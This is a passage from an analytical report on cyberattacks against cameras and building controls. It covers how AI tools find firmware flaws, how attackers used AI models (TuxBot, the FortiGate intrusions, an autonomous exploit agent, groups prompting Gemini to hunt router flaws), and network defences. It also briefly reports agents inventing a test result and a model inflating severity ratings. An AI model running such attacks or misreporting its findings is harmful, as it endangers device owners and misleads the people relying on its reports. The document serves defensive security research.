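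The Lappeenranta case suggests that building controllers are also poorly suited to botnets. When a heating controller is overloaded, residents get cold and someone checks the controller. A hijacked camera can usually keep filming while it attacks someone else, so its owner may not notice for months.

The evidence that variety in equipment protects buildings is mixed. Each building has its own arrangement of equipment, so an attacker who wants to do more than switch things off has to work out what each controller does. The lockouts fit this explanation, because they used a feature of a single standard that worked the same way on devices from different makers. But BACnet is just as common and open, and has not had a comparable wave of known attacks.

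Unusual equipment does not seem to be especially hard to break into either. Researchers in Switzerland built a test environment with several building protocols, including KNX and both the classic and encrypted versions of BACnet. Marek, Oberli and colleagues report in *A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation* that participants in a single hackathon there found critical vulnerabilities. If variety in equipment protects a building, it does so mainly by making attacks less worthwhile to develop, and cheap AI labour would weaken that protection.

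Poor reporting hides some attacks. The German building had no logs, and Limes kept its clients' names confidential. The count of 20 comes from one small company's investigations, so it would miss a firm that just bought new devices. Metropolitan.fi quoted Antti Koskinen of Fidelix, which made the Lappeenranta controllers, as saying there had been earlier attacks in Finland. He later spoke of dozens of cases, some of which nobody had recognised as attacks because the equipment just seemed to be malfunctioning. Koskinen had little reason to exaggerate, since these were his own company's products.

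Underreporting is a weaker explanation for the scarcity of lockouts, because tenants notice when the lights and heating fail. Limes also set up a decoy building system after the German case to attract the attackers, and by late December 2021 nobody had attacked it. One decoy over a couple of months isn't conclusive, but a single Telnet honeypot in 2016 would have caught Mirai within hours. The attacks most likely to be missing from the record are those in which an intruder uses a controller to send traffic or reach other computers without disrupting the building.

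## AI tools finding flaws in camera and device firmware

In the best-documented cases of AI finding flaws in device firmware, a person chose the device and a model did much of the code reading. Manufacturers rarely publish their firmware's source code, so a researcher has to work backwards from the machine code (reverse engineering). Software can translate machine code into something closer to source code, but the result lacks the names the programmers gave each part, so a researcher may have to read hundreds of nameless functions to find the few that handle messages from outside. Language models read such code quickly, and an hour of a model's time costs much less than an hour of a specialist's.

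### An old Vivotek flaw, tested without a camera

The security team at Akamai, a company that delivers and filters web traffic, examined old firmware from the Taiwanese camera maker Vivotek because attackers add such devices to botnets. *Command Injection in Vivotek Legacy Firmware* (Cashdollar, 2026) reports that the team used AI reverse-engineering tools to find a flaw that lets an outsider run commands with full control of the camera. The tools also helped the team confirm the flaw and write a working exploit.

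Cashdollar doesn't name the tools or say how much direction they needed. He has more than 20 years of experience and has documented over 300 flaws, so the case shows how AI can help an expert but not how much it would help a beginner. Researchers routinely look for this type of mistake.

The team couldn't get an affected camera, so it set up a computer to imitate one. Having to obtain the hardware used to discourage this kind of research, particularly for models that shops no longer sell. Cashdollar lists 37 affected models and 20 firmware versions.

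But the imitation leaves open whether an attacker would need a login on a camera in use. The team ran the flawed program directly, under conditions it had set up itself, and did not attack a complete camera over a network. It inferred that an attacker probably wouldn't need a login because the firmware seemed to have no passwords set, but an owner may have set one after the camera left the factory. In his closing summary, Cashdollar drops the "likely" and writes that attackers need no authentication. He names no fixed version, so owners of these models would do best to keep them off the internet.

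### The Tapo C200: a weekend to find, five months to fix

*TP-Link Tapo C200* gives a much fuller account of how the researcher and the AI models divided the work. The Tapo C200 is a home camera that costs less than €20. The researcher, evilsocket, picked the camera, obtained its firmware, unlocked it with a tool other people had written, and decided which parts to study. The AI model Grok searched hundreds of web pages for earlier work on the camera. Two of Anthropic's Claude models explained what functions did and gave them sensible names. After a few rounds, the code read almost like the original.

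The researcher quickly found a secret encryption key in the firmware, which anyone on the same network as a camera could use to decrypt some of its traffic. The researcher also found four flaws that an attacker can exploit without logging in. Two crash the camera, and a third disconnects it from its Wi-Fi network. The fourth reveals which Wi-Fi networks are nearby, which an attacker could use to work out the camera's location to within a few metres. About 25,000 of these cameras were exposed.

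A botnet operator could have done little with these flaws as published, because none of them gives control of the camera. The researcher made little effort to turn the crashes into a takeover, partly because the camera's type of processor was unfamiliar, so the case doesn't show whether the models could have taken that step.

TP-Link took much longer to respond than the researcher had taken to find the flaws.

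| Date | Event | Days since report |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2025 | Researcher reports the flaws, TP-Link acknowledges | 0 |
| 22 August 2025 | TP-Link says it is still reviewing the report | 31 |
| 27 September 2025 | TP-Link promises a patch by the end of November | 67 |
| 4 December 2025 | TP-Link postpones the patch to the following week | 135 |
| 19 December 2025 | Researcher publishes the findings | 150 |
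| 20 December 2025 | TP-Link publishes an advisory on three of the flaws | 151 |

TP-Link says it aims to patch flaws within 90 days, about as long as Hikvision and Dahua took in 2021. Its advisory appeared one day after the researcher went public, which suggests TP-Link could have published it sooner. The research started as a weekend project, and even if better models had cut that to an afternoon, owners would still have waited about five months.

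The researcher also points out that TP-Link assigns the catalogue numbers for flaws in its own products, and advertises having fewer than its competitors. A company in that position has a reason to number as few flaws as possible, so a short list of published flaws is weak evidence that a camera is safe.

### Claude Opus 5 and a desk full of devices

Schlarp's *Everything I own, owned* describes tests from August 2026 in which a model did more of the work. He gave Claude Opus 5 the firmware and update software for five devices on and around his desk. He set broad goals, such as documenting the whole firmware and finding hidden functions, and let the model interact with the devices as it worked. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* identifies him as a senior security engineer at Amazon.

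| Device | Model's working time (hours) | Messages from Schlarp | Main security finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 3.7 | 33 | Altered firmware can keep the recording light off |
| Monitor | 1.2 | 13 | Almost no protection against altered firmware |
| Microphone | 4.2 | 32 | Mute light can differ from the real mute setting |
| Video capture adapter | 1.5 | 10 | No protection against altered firmware |
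| Wi-Fi desk light | 2.4 | 10 | An attacker can switch off the check on updates |

That comes to about 13 hours of model time and 98 messages, some of which were only instructions to continue. Schlarp started work on the capture adapter before going to bed, and by morning the model had taken the firmware apart and written a working update program.

The webcam plugs into a computer rather than a network, so an attacker would have to control that computer before accessing the webcam's firmware. The recording light matters to the person in front of the webcam, but the result doesn't measure how many cameras a stranger can reach.

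The desk light is closer to building equipment, because it accepts commands from anyone on the same Wi-Fi network. It was also the only one of the five with a serious check on its updates, rejecting firmware without the manufacturer's digital signature. Claude found a flaw that disabled the check, and Schlarp confirmed it by installing firmware he had changed. He says he has also taken control of a Dell display and an Eaton backup power unit, but he has not documented that work. Backup power units are common in office server rooms.

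Schlarp is an expert who knew what to ask for and how to tell whether an answer was right. He tested most of the results on the real devices, but he hasn't yet risked installing altered firmware on the expensive monitor. Still, sending ten messages and waiting overnight takes little expert labour. None of these products would obviously justify a month of professional research, but each took the model only a few hours.

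Schlarp worries about malware that could break into devices near an infected computer. He thinks this hasn't happened because attackers had to reverse engineer each device model separately and needed the hardware to test the result. An AI agent can now do the reverse engineering, and the malware can test its attacks on devices attached to the infected computer. This is speculation, though he says he wouldn't be surprised if such malware already existed. Lack of hardware was never much of an obstacle for criminals targeting exposed cameras, because they can test an attack on a stranger's camera.

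### Why a 95% success rate does not describe real cameras

*VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of two AI agents, built with ChatGPT 5.1, that exploited known flaws and did not look for new ones. One agent scanned a target, looked up its flaws and planned the attacks. The other chose the tools and ran them. The agents succeeded in 247 of 260 runs (95%), and most attacks took less than a minute.

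The targets were practice systems with deliberate flaws. IoTGoat is firmware that security teams use for exercises, and Metasploitable2 is a computer built for the same purpose. The researchers ran ten attacks 20 times each on IoTGoat, which accounted for 200 of the runs. The success rate therefore measures how consistently the agents could repeat ten attacks on one virtual device, not the share of 200 different devices they could break into.

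The agents also had a lot of help. When an attack needed a script, they could take one from a public collection. They were already on the target's network, where another machine simulated a legitimate user, and in one attack they intercepted the administrator's password as it crossed the network. In one published example, the model's explanation for its choice of script mentioned the IoTGoat exercise by name, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of the exercise.

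In the 11 failures on IoTGoat, the model refused five times, wrote faulty commands five times and invented a result once, so the target's defences had little to do with them. An attacker with a model that never refused would have done slightly better. Conditions in real buildings would lower the success rate much more than refusals did, because many devices are patched, sit behind a firewall or run a version for which nobody has published an exploit.

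In the imaginary town with 1,000 cameras, 120 were both exposed and vulnerable. An agent that succeeded against 95% of those would take over 114 cameras, or 11% of the total. A simple script with the same exploit could do about as well. But the experiment suggests that someone who can't choose and run such tools could leave the job to an agent, which would probably increase the number of attackers more than the number of cameras each one can reach.

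### False alarms and the cost of checking them

Automatic tools for finding flaws have existed for decades, and their main weakness is false alarms. If two out of three warnings are wrong, someone has to spend days checking them.

*FirmAgent*, a study by Ji, Zhang and colleagues presented in February 2026, describes a system for finding flaws in device firmware. The system runs part of the firmware on emulated hardware and sends it varied inputs for an hour to find where outside data enters the program. A language model then follows that data through the code to check whether it can reach a risky operation. A second agent writes a test that should trigger the flaw.

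Researchers tested the system on 14 firmware images, mostly from routers. It raised 200 alerts, of which 182 were real flaws, and 140 of those were previously unknown. Only one image came from a camera, a D-Link model, and 11 of its 12 alerts were real flaws. HermeScan, an older tool that does not use a language model, raised 215 alerts on the same firmware, of which 71 were real. When the researchers switched off the steps in which the language model tidied the code and double-checked each alert, false alarms rose from 18 to 60.

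The whole test took 14 hours of running time, or less than five minutes per real flaw, though it ran on a powerful server. On real devices, 167 of the 182 tests worked without changes, and the other 15 needed small corrections by hand.

The 91% accuracy applies only to firmware that the system can run. Ji and colleagues selected images that they could emulate successfully, and they say that emulation often fails, especially on newer firmware. Buildings with old equipment may therefore be more exposed than those with new equipment, because old firmware may be the easiest to study this way.

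*FirmAgent* also shows how slowly such discoveries reach the public record. Only 17 of the flaws had catalogue numbers when the study appeared, so an owner who checked the catalogue would have missed most of the others.

Agents with less supporting software make more basic mistakes. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), researchers gave agents small pieces of real device firmware. One agent reported a flaw in the Bluetooth encryption because it found blank keys in the file, which the researchers later determined was a false alarm. They concluded that people still had to set the standard of proof. The firmware could also be too long for the model to process at once.

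Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that their AI tool found 38 flaws in three household robots (a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner). They overstate the time saved when they say the work would once have taken months of specialised research. A separate human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours, and in the study's own comparison the tool was three to five times faster than experts, not hundreds of times. The abstract calls the discovery automated, but the method section describes a human operator guiding the process. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool.

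All the robot lawnmowers of that model shared one login, which led the tool to a central cloud server and 267 connected machines. A camera manufacturer that made the same mistake could expose even cameras that their owners had put behind a firewall.

Prices are harder to find than running times, and the best stand-in is from *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), which studied warnings about ordinary industrial software. Checking a warning cost 12 cents with the most expensive model and took a person 10 to 20 minutes. At those rates, checking HermeScan's 215 alerts would cost about $26 with a model or take a specialist 36 to 72 hours. Firmware would probably cost more because the model has to work without the original source code, and the $26 doesn't cover finding the warnings or testing a device. Even at twenty times the price, checking the alerts would cost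 about $500, which a hobbyist or small botnet operator could afford.

### The camera flaws that AI did not find

In 2024 GreyNoise announced that it had discovered two zero-days in live-streaming cameras with the help of AI. An attacker had already found the flaws and was trying an automated exploit against many addresses when one of GreyNoise's sensors recorded the attempt. An AI tool flagged the traffic as unusual, and human analysts then worked out which flaws the exploit used.

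AI therefore detected an attack, which is a different and more encouraging result.

### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

These camera cases are a tiny part of a wider rise in published flaws. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that changes in how organisations report flaws also contributed, so researchers did not necessarily find twice as many.

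VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4% in November. In its half-year report, the company calculated the share by dividing the number of flaws that attackers were first seen using in a period, whatever their age, by the number published in that period. The percentage can therefore stay low because more flaws are published, and it doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a newly published flaw.

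It is also unclear which months the 1.4% covers. If it applied to all 100,222 flaws, about 1,400 would have been exploited, compared with 495 in the first half of the year. Either exploitation sped up sharply after June, or the November figure repeats the one from the half-year report. A stable share would be reassuring only if the November figure is a repeat.

A better measure is how many flaws attackers exploit soon after publication. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The surge in new flaws had therefore not yet led to more early exploitation, though Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces months or years later.

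Maintainers have not fixed flaws as fast as AI tools have found them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and keeps a public ledger of the results. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings by early November and made 7,349 of them public. The table combines VulnCheck's figures with the number awaiting a fix, which comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an article about VulnCheck's review.

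| Status in the public ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the project, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Remainder | 193 |

Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November, but only 15 fixes. It says independent human review is the slowest step. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the model's severity ratings also tend to be too high. The model rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

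Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings are genuine. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring files, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Both figures could be accurate, because a report can describe a real bug that no attacker could exploit, and curl is only one project.

The figure of 217 probably undercounts what Glasswing has fixed. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed findings while the ledger showed 202. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger covers only open-source software, so flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products are not counted. VulnCheck also sells a service that ranks which flaws customers should fix first, which is easier to sell if most flaws don't matter. But even 421 would be a small fraction of the findings, and fixes are easier for open-source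 projects in one respect, because they can publish a fix without testing it on 37 camera models.

### Do new flaws matter while old ones still work?

Judging by the attacks on cameras so far, new flaws would probably add little to what attackers can already do. CameraSwarm's operator took over thousands of cameras with guessed passwords and flaws from 2021, and attackers are still trying a Hikvision flaw from 2017. Someone who already has more vulnerable cameras than they can use gains little from another way into the same ones.

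VulnCheck's figures seem to support this, because by mid-year attackers had used only 1.3% of the AI-found flaws it counted, about the same share as for flaws in general. But it counted only flaws that somebody had reported and credited to AI. An attacker who finds a flaw with an AI agent will keep it secret, and defenders who notice the attack will have no reason to record how the attacker found the flaw. The exploited products that Garrity names include Windows and Linux but no cameras. So although the 1.3% figure is good evidence that publishing AI-found flaws has not caused a wave of attacks, it can't reliably show what attackers can find for themselves.

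New flaws could give attackers access to more cameras because they could open devices that the old flaws can't. If CYFIRMA's 2022 sample was typical, the 2021 Hikvision flaw would open about 840,000 of some three million exposed devices. A new flaw in the current firmware could open up to 2.16 million more, including well-maintained cameras with strong passwords. The actual number would be smaller, since no single flaw is likely to affect every model, but it could still exceed the number an attacker would gain by trying the 2021 flaw again.

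The risk may change more for less common equipment. Few experts would have spent a month studying an old Vivotek camera or a desk light, but AI tools helped to find flaws in the camera without one to test, and in the light within hours.

The distinction between old and new flaws is also unclear in firmware, where a flaw can be new to a device's owner even though someone published it years ago. Manufacturers build much of their firmware from open-source parts, and *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* describes how a device often contains a frozen copy that lags behind the original project's fixes. The researchers had an agent check whether known flaws in the original were still present in the copy. When an open-source project fixes a flaw that Anthropic found, the fix can also help an attacker find the same flaw in devices that use the old code.

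Defenders can run the same searches, and manufacturers have the source code, the hardware and the right to issue updates. AI-assisted searching may well make supported cameras safer over time if their owners install those updates. Cameras past their end of support don't get them, so cheap flaw-finding is most dangerous for old equipment that has so far received little attention.

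## Attackers who used AI: the TuxBot botnet and related cases

Attackers have used language models to write malware, to break into networks and, probably in at least one case, to find a flaw that nobody had reported. The risk to a building depends on the use. A model that writes malware saves a botnet operator some programming, while one that runs a campaign lets someone with modest skills attack many networks. A model that finds new flaws could let attackers into devices whose owners have installed every update and chosen good passwords.

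### A botnet with a model's notes left in the code

In July 2026, the Unit 42 team at Palo Alto Networks described TuxBot v3, a kit for building and running a botnet, after obtaining its full source code. Parts of the code descend from Mirai and Aisuru, but a language model wrote a significant share.

TuxBot's code contains unusually direct evidence of AI authorship. Programmers leave comments in their code to explain it, and many of TuxBot's comments are a model's running notes on its task. They refer to "the user" and include corrections that begin "Wait" or "Actually". One reads, "I created them so I should know?" Nobody has an obvious reason to fake these notes. About 60 files also open with an identical warning that the code is for education and authorised research, but that alone would prove little because people who publish attack tools have long added such warnings.

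Unit 42 thinks AI may have allowed a single developer to build a kit with encrypted communications and a control panel for renting out attacks. The work may still have been slow, since the project's earliest trace dates from January 2025, a year before the first sample surfaced.

Some of the kit's features add little to what it can do. It builds the malware for 17 types of processor, but these include IBM mainframes and two families of chips that went out of production years ago. A few of the other types cover most cameras. Its menu lists 78 attack types, but they rely on six routines, one of which is an empty placeholder. A developer can use an AI model to produce extras like these with almost no effort, so a long list of features is a poorer guide to the developer's skill than it used to be.

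### Password guessing worked, most exploits did not

Unit 42 estimates that about 70% of the kit works, but it lists only 13 of 24 components as functional. The estimate presumably gives more weight to essential functions such as infecting a device, receiving commands and flooding a target.

TuxBot has 1,496 username and password pairs for guessing device logins, 24 times as many as Mirai had. The developer copied the list from an older project, so AI did not contribute to it. TuxBot also has several methods for restarting itself after a reboot, which Mirai could not do. Switching an infected camera off and on therefore might not remove it, although several of these methods rely on features that a small camera may lack.

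The kit also contains code to exploit flaws in more than 30 families of connected devices. The code comes in four sets, three of which did nothing when the malware ran. The fourth contains two scanners, one of which depended on a download server that is no longer active. The other looks for devices with Android's debugging function left open, the same mistake that let Kimwolf grow so large. That is a setup error, so the working part of TuxBot exploited almost no software flaws.

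Most of the failures came from AI output that nobody had checked, apparently because the developer trusted code that looked right. For example, the code protects the operators' own passwords with a simpler method than the well-known one named in its comments. Unit 42 says a manual review would have caught the main errors immediately.

TuxBot is poor evidence that language models can't write working exploits. Most of the AI-written tests in the *FirmAgent* study worked on real devices. TuxBot's developer seems to have hardly tested the exploits, but seems to have tested the flooding attacks carefully, since the archive holds 254 automatic test reports on them.

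Fixing the exploits would also add less than their number suggests. The flaws that Unit 42 identifies by catalogue number are all public, and RondoDox's operators were already trying many published exploits on every address they found.

### Better versions, but no count of infections

Unit 42 considers it highly likely that corrected versions exist. The first sample was a development build, and the team detected six newer samples in April 2026. A control server that appeared in March identifies itself differently from the one in the source code, so the operator has probably changed the program. Unit 42 also repaired several broken features with a few prompts to a language model.

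Those repairs are easy, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer could have made them too and didn't. An operator can't easily tell an exploit that fails silently from a device that isn't vulnerable. The new server and samples suggest that somebody kept working on TuxBot, but they don't show that its exploits now work.

Unit 42 also gives no count of infected devices. It documents samples, a control server and a download server. One screenshot of the control panel shows a single connected device, which was probably a test machine.

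*AI-Assisted TuxBot v3 IoT Botnet Actively Exploits Devices for DDoS Attacks* (2026), a machine-written OECD database entry, says that the botnet has hijacked devices and caused "harm to property and communities". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, warns readers not to treat these entries as its official view. Unit 42's evidence supports the claim that someone is distributing the malware, but not the claim of harm.

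Real infections are still plausible, because shared servers link TuxBot to Aisuru's tools and to a group known for running several botnets at once. But such a group could already build botnets without AI, so infections would not show that AI had enabled a new attacker.

### Six hundred firewalls and no new flaws

With help from AI, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, according to Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The attacker looked for management pages exposed to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. Amazon saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls. Owners could have prevented these break-ins by taking the pages off the internet or requiring a second proof of identity.

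The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and suggest next steps. As in the CameraSwarm case, investigators know this because the attacker left files on an open server. The files included AI-written attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. Once, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's internal network and working logins, and asked for a plan to reach more systems.

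AWS concludes that one person or a small group achieved what would once have required a much larger and more skilled team, but the number of firewalls alone doesn't show this. CameraSwarm's operator took over about 415 devices a day with no sign of AI, while this attacker took over about 15. The comparison is rough because firewalls are scarcer than cameras and usually better protected, but guessing passwords at scale was easy long before language models.

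AI probably helped more after each break-in. The firewalls' settings contained passwords and a description of the network behind them, and the attacker used AI-written scripts to decrypt and sort this information. The attacker then entered companies' internal networks, stole complete databases of staff logins from several of them, and targeted backup servers, a common preparation for ransomware.

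AI did not help the FortiGate attacker enough to beat good defences. The attacker's own notes record repeated failures against patched services and closed ports, and the attacker usually moved on to an easier victim. When security software blocked Akira's ransomware, its operators found a webcam and used that instead. The FortiGate attacker struggled to adapt in this way, even with AI help, though models have improved a great deal since February.

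The case matters for buildings because a firewall is often the only thing between the internet and an old camera. The imaginary town had 480 cameras with vulnerable firmware that were not exposed. An attacker who controls the firewall in front of such a camera may be able to reach it, and the stolen settings help show where it is. Amazon also found groups of breached firewalls that seemed to belong to one managed service provider, a contractor that runs networks for many clients. If that contractor reuses a password, all of its clients are at risk, like the customers of a careless camera installer.

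### Attacks that run without a person

Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, found that in the first half of 2026 most attackers who used AI were still adding it to existing methods. By September, Google was seeing more autonomous use in live operations, according to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026). In one such case, a criminal's system of several AI agents compromised thousands of logins in less than six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026).

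Some of these systems are available to anyone, including Cairn, an open-source program that takes a target and an objective and directs AI agents to look for weaknesses and break in. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre (2026) identified more than 20 exposed control panels that probably belonged to malicious users. This took some judgement because legitimate security testers had also left panels open. The number of panels also doesn't show how many victims there were.

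The most automated case came to light in November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's analysts found on an exposed server and named exploit_agent. The system monitored widely used software for security updates and compared the code before and after each one to infer what the vendor had fixed. It then wrote an exploit and launched it, with no person involved at any stage.

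The server also held stolen data, mostly pointing to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not disclose the number of victims (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Neither journalist mentions cameras or building controls among the targets.

A system like this could be turned on cameras, but it would have the extra work of getting the firmware and reverse engineering it, which AI tools have made much easier. It tries each exploit on a real target, so unlike TuxBot's developer, it would detect whether its code worked. Owners who usually install updates within a few weeks would be most at risk, since an attack might arrive before they install the update.

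Otto reports that automated attack tools leave a lot of traces, which should help a company that monitors its network but won't help much in a building that keeps no logs.

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One month does not establish a trend, and Otto does not link the increase to particular AI tools. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Matthews that most attackers were "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale.

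### A zero-day that a model probably helped to find

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes a more worrying use of AI by a group of criminals who planned a mass attack with a zero-day. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web page, and it let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password. Google alerted the vendor and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

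Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The script had textbook-style explanatory notes and a made-up severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

Google also points to the type of flaw. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the program's own security check. Traditional tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss such contradictions, while a language model can work out what the developer intended and notice the exception. This makes it more likely that a model found the flaw, but people find such mistakes too.

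The attacker also needed a valid password, so the flaw was much less powerful than the Hikvision and Dahua flaws of 2021. For buildings, the type of mistake is more relevant than the product it was found in. If models are good at spotting errors in a program's rules for whom to trust, they may also be good at finding ways past the login on a camera or door panel.

### What attackers want from embedded devices

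Google's May report also describes attackers studying embedded devices, which are products with a built-in computer, such as routers and cameras. A group that Google calls UNC2814 told Google's Gemini model to act as a security expert and asked for help finding flaws in TP-Link firmware that would let the group run code without logging in. TP-Link makes both routers and cameras, but Google's example request concerns routers. Google does not report that the group found any such flaws.

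The researcher who studied TP-Link's Tapo camera had used AI in much the same way, but UNC2814 presumably has more time and money, and no reason to tell the vendor what it finds.

Another group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check that exploits for them worked. Google says it would be impractical to build such a collection of exploits without AI. The same approach would suit equipment in buildings that has old published flaws, but Google does not say which products the group studied.

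Attackers may also want the devices to hide where their attacks come from. APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to help write software that probably manages a network of relays for this purpose. The software supports routers and mobile Wi-Fi units. Cameras can also relay traffic, so a hijacked camera would be useful for this even if it filmed nothing of interest.

Attackers don't always pay for the AI they use. Google found them automatically cycling through accounts to exploit free trials, and its September report described the theft of access to paid AI services. Someone else could therefore be paying the few dollars it costs to have an agent study an obscure door panel.

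### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for the uses of AI that matter least to a well-maintained building.

| Use of AI | Clearest case | Evidence | Link to building equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | TuxBot | Model's notes left in the code | Aimed at connected devices, no infections shown |
| Running a campaign | exploit_agent, with the FortiGate case as a partly automated example | Files on the attackers' own servers | None reported |
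| Finding a flaw that attackers then use | Two-factor bypass | Style of the script and type of flaw | None reported |

None of these accounts describes an attacker using an AI-found flaw against a camera, an access control system or a BMS. In the two-factor case, Google may have stopped the criminals before they attacked anyone.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no attacker has exploited a flaw found by a model. Most cameras and door panels keep too few records for an investigator to recover the exploit, let alone show how the attacker found the flaw.

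Investigators also learned about the FortiGate operator, the people behind exploit_agent and many Cairn users because these attackers had carelessly left servers open to the internet. Public cases are therefore likely to make attackers who use AI look less competent than they are. An operator who used an agent to find a new recorder flaw and secured the server would probably be counted as running an ordinary botnet.

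## Network designs and product rules that reduce exposure

A landlord can't repair a camera's firmware, but can control which machines connect to it. Four changes to the eight-storey office building would interrupt most of the attacks described so far. None of them depends on knowing which flaw an attacker will use, so they also help against flaws that AI agents have yet to find.

### Redesigning the office building

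The cheapest change is to have the firewall block every connection that starts outside the building. Attackers then can't find the cameras with an internet scan or connect to them directly. The CameraSwarm operator took over 14,530 devices, only 283 of them through the vendor relay. If the rest were all directly exposed, as seems likely, this change would have prevented 98% of the takeovers.

Changing the firewall costs almost nothing, but finding every connection takes work. Umbelino notes that exposed industrial devices often sit behind mobile modems, which ordinary monitoring misses. The lift company may have such a modem in the motor room, bypassing the landlord's firewall. Anyone who used to connect directly to the cameras also needs another way to view them. The change also doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside the network, for instance through a tenant's infected laptop.

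Separate networks limit what an intruder can reach. The landlord puts the cameras and recorders on one network, the doors on another and the building controls on a third, and keeps all three apart from the tenants' computers. Each camera can then reach only its recorder. This would have blocked Akira's webcam attack, and it would stop a hijacked TV box in a meeting room from trying passwords on the cameras.

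Most business network switches can divide one set of cables into several virtual networks, so the owner may not have to buy a second physical network. But somebody has to list the connections the building uses. If they forget the one between the door system and the energy software, it gets blocked and the heating stays on for empty floors.

Devices within each network can also still reach one another. An intruder who gets into one camera can try its password on the other 59, and classic BACnet controllers still accept commands from any machine that can reach them. The guards' PC has to connect to the cameras, so an intruder who takes over that PC, as in the GeoVision break-ins, can reach the cameras too.

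Restricting outgoing traffic makes hijacked devices less profitable to attackers. A camera that records to a box in the same building rarely needs the internet, so the firewall can block all its outgoing connections except to a few approved destinations. A botnet operator who hijacks the camera then can't send it orders or use it to flood a website. The same rule blocks the vendor relay without anyone having to keep track of Dahua's many relay addresses. Limiting network traffic was enough to end the heating failures in Lappeenranta, which is some evidence that this approach works for building controls.

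The landlord loses the phone app, and loses automatic updates unless the manufacturer's update server is on the approved list. Much of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise have been flooded with traffic, so the landlord has less reason to make the effort.

Each engineer at a contractor, such as a heating firm, gets their own account on a gateway instead of sharing one login with the whole firm. The gateway requires a second proof of identity, opens a connection to one system for a limited time, and keeps a record. An intruder with a stolen login might reach the heating for an afternoon, but not the doors. The landlord has to pay for the gateway and for someone to create and delete accounts, sometimes in the middle of the night when the boiler has failed.

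The gateway is exposed to the internet, and both the FortiGate attacker and Akira got in through this kind of equipment. Still, one gateway is much easier to keep up to date than sixty cameras.

Nearly every security agency recommends this kind of network segmentation, but published comparisons of network break-ins at buildings with and without it are hard to find. The case for it rests on individual incidents and on reasoning about what an attacker needs.

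### Four ways to connect from outside

The landlord still wants to view the car park cameras from home. With port forwarding, the firewall passes outside connections straight to the recorder. A VPN uses an encrypted connection to make a remote computer behave as if it were inside the building. An identity-checking gateway gives the user access to one application rather than the whole network. The building's phone app already connects through a vendor relay. In a fully cloud-managed system, the vendor's platform also holds the settings, user accounts and often the video.

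| Design | What strangers can contact | What an attacker needs | What one failure can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port forwarding | The recorder or camera | A guessed password or a flaw in the device | That site, and others set up the same way |
| VPN or gateway | The VPN or gateway | A valid login or a flaw in the gateway | Whatever that login or gateway can reach |
| Vendor relay | The manufacturer's relay | A way through the relay, then usually a password or flaw | Any camera with cloud access switched on |
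| Cloud-managed system | The vendor's platform | A customer's login, or one belonging to the vendor's staff | One customer, or all of them |

Port forwarding is the worst of the four, because it exposes the device that is least likely to have current firmware. The choice among the others depends on who will maintain the system. A company with an IT department should probably run a gateway. A landlord with one building and no technical staff might be safer with a cloud-managed system than with a VPN server that nobody updates. The vendor then does the patching, but the landlord also depends on the vendor to protect its staff's logins.

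### Verkada and the cost of central management

Verkada, a US company, sells cloud-managed cameras and door controls. On 8 and 9 March 2021, intruders got into a customer support server that Verkada had misconfigured and left open to the internet. According to Verkada's *Summary* of the incident, the server held administrator credentials that staff used for jobs such as adjusting the exposure on a customer's cameras. The intruders used these credentials to log in to a support website and impersonate the customers.

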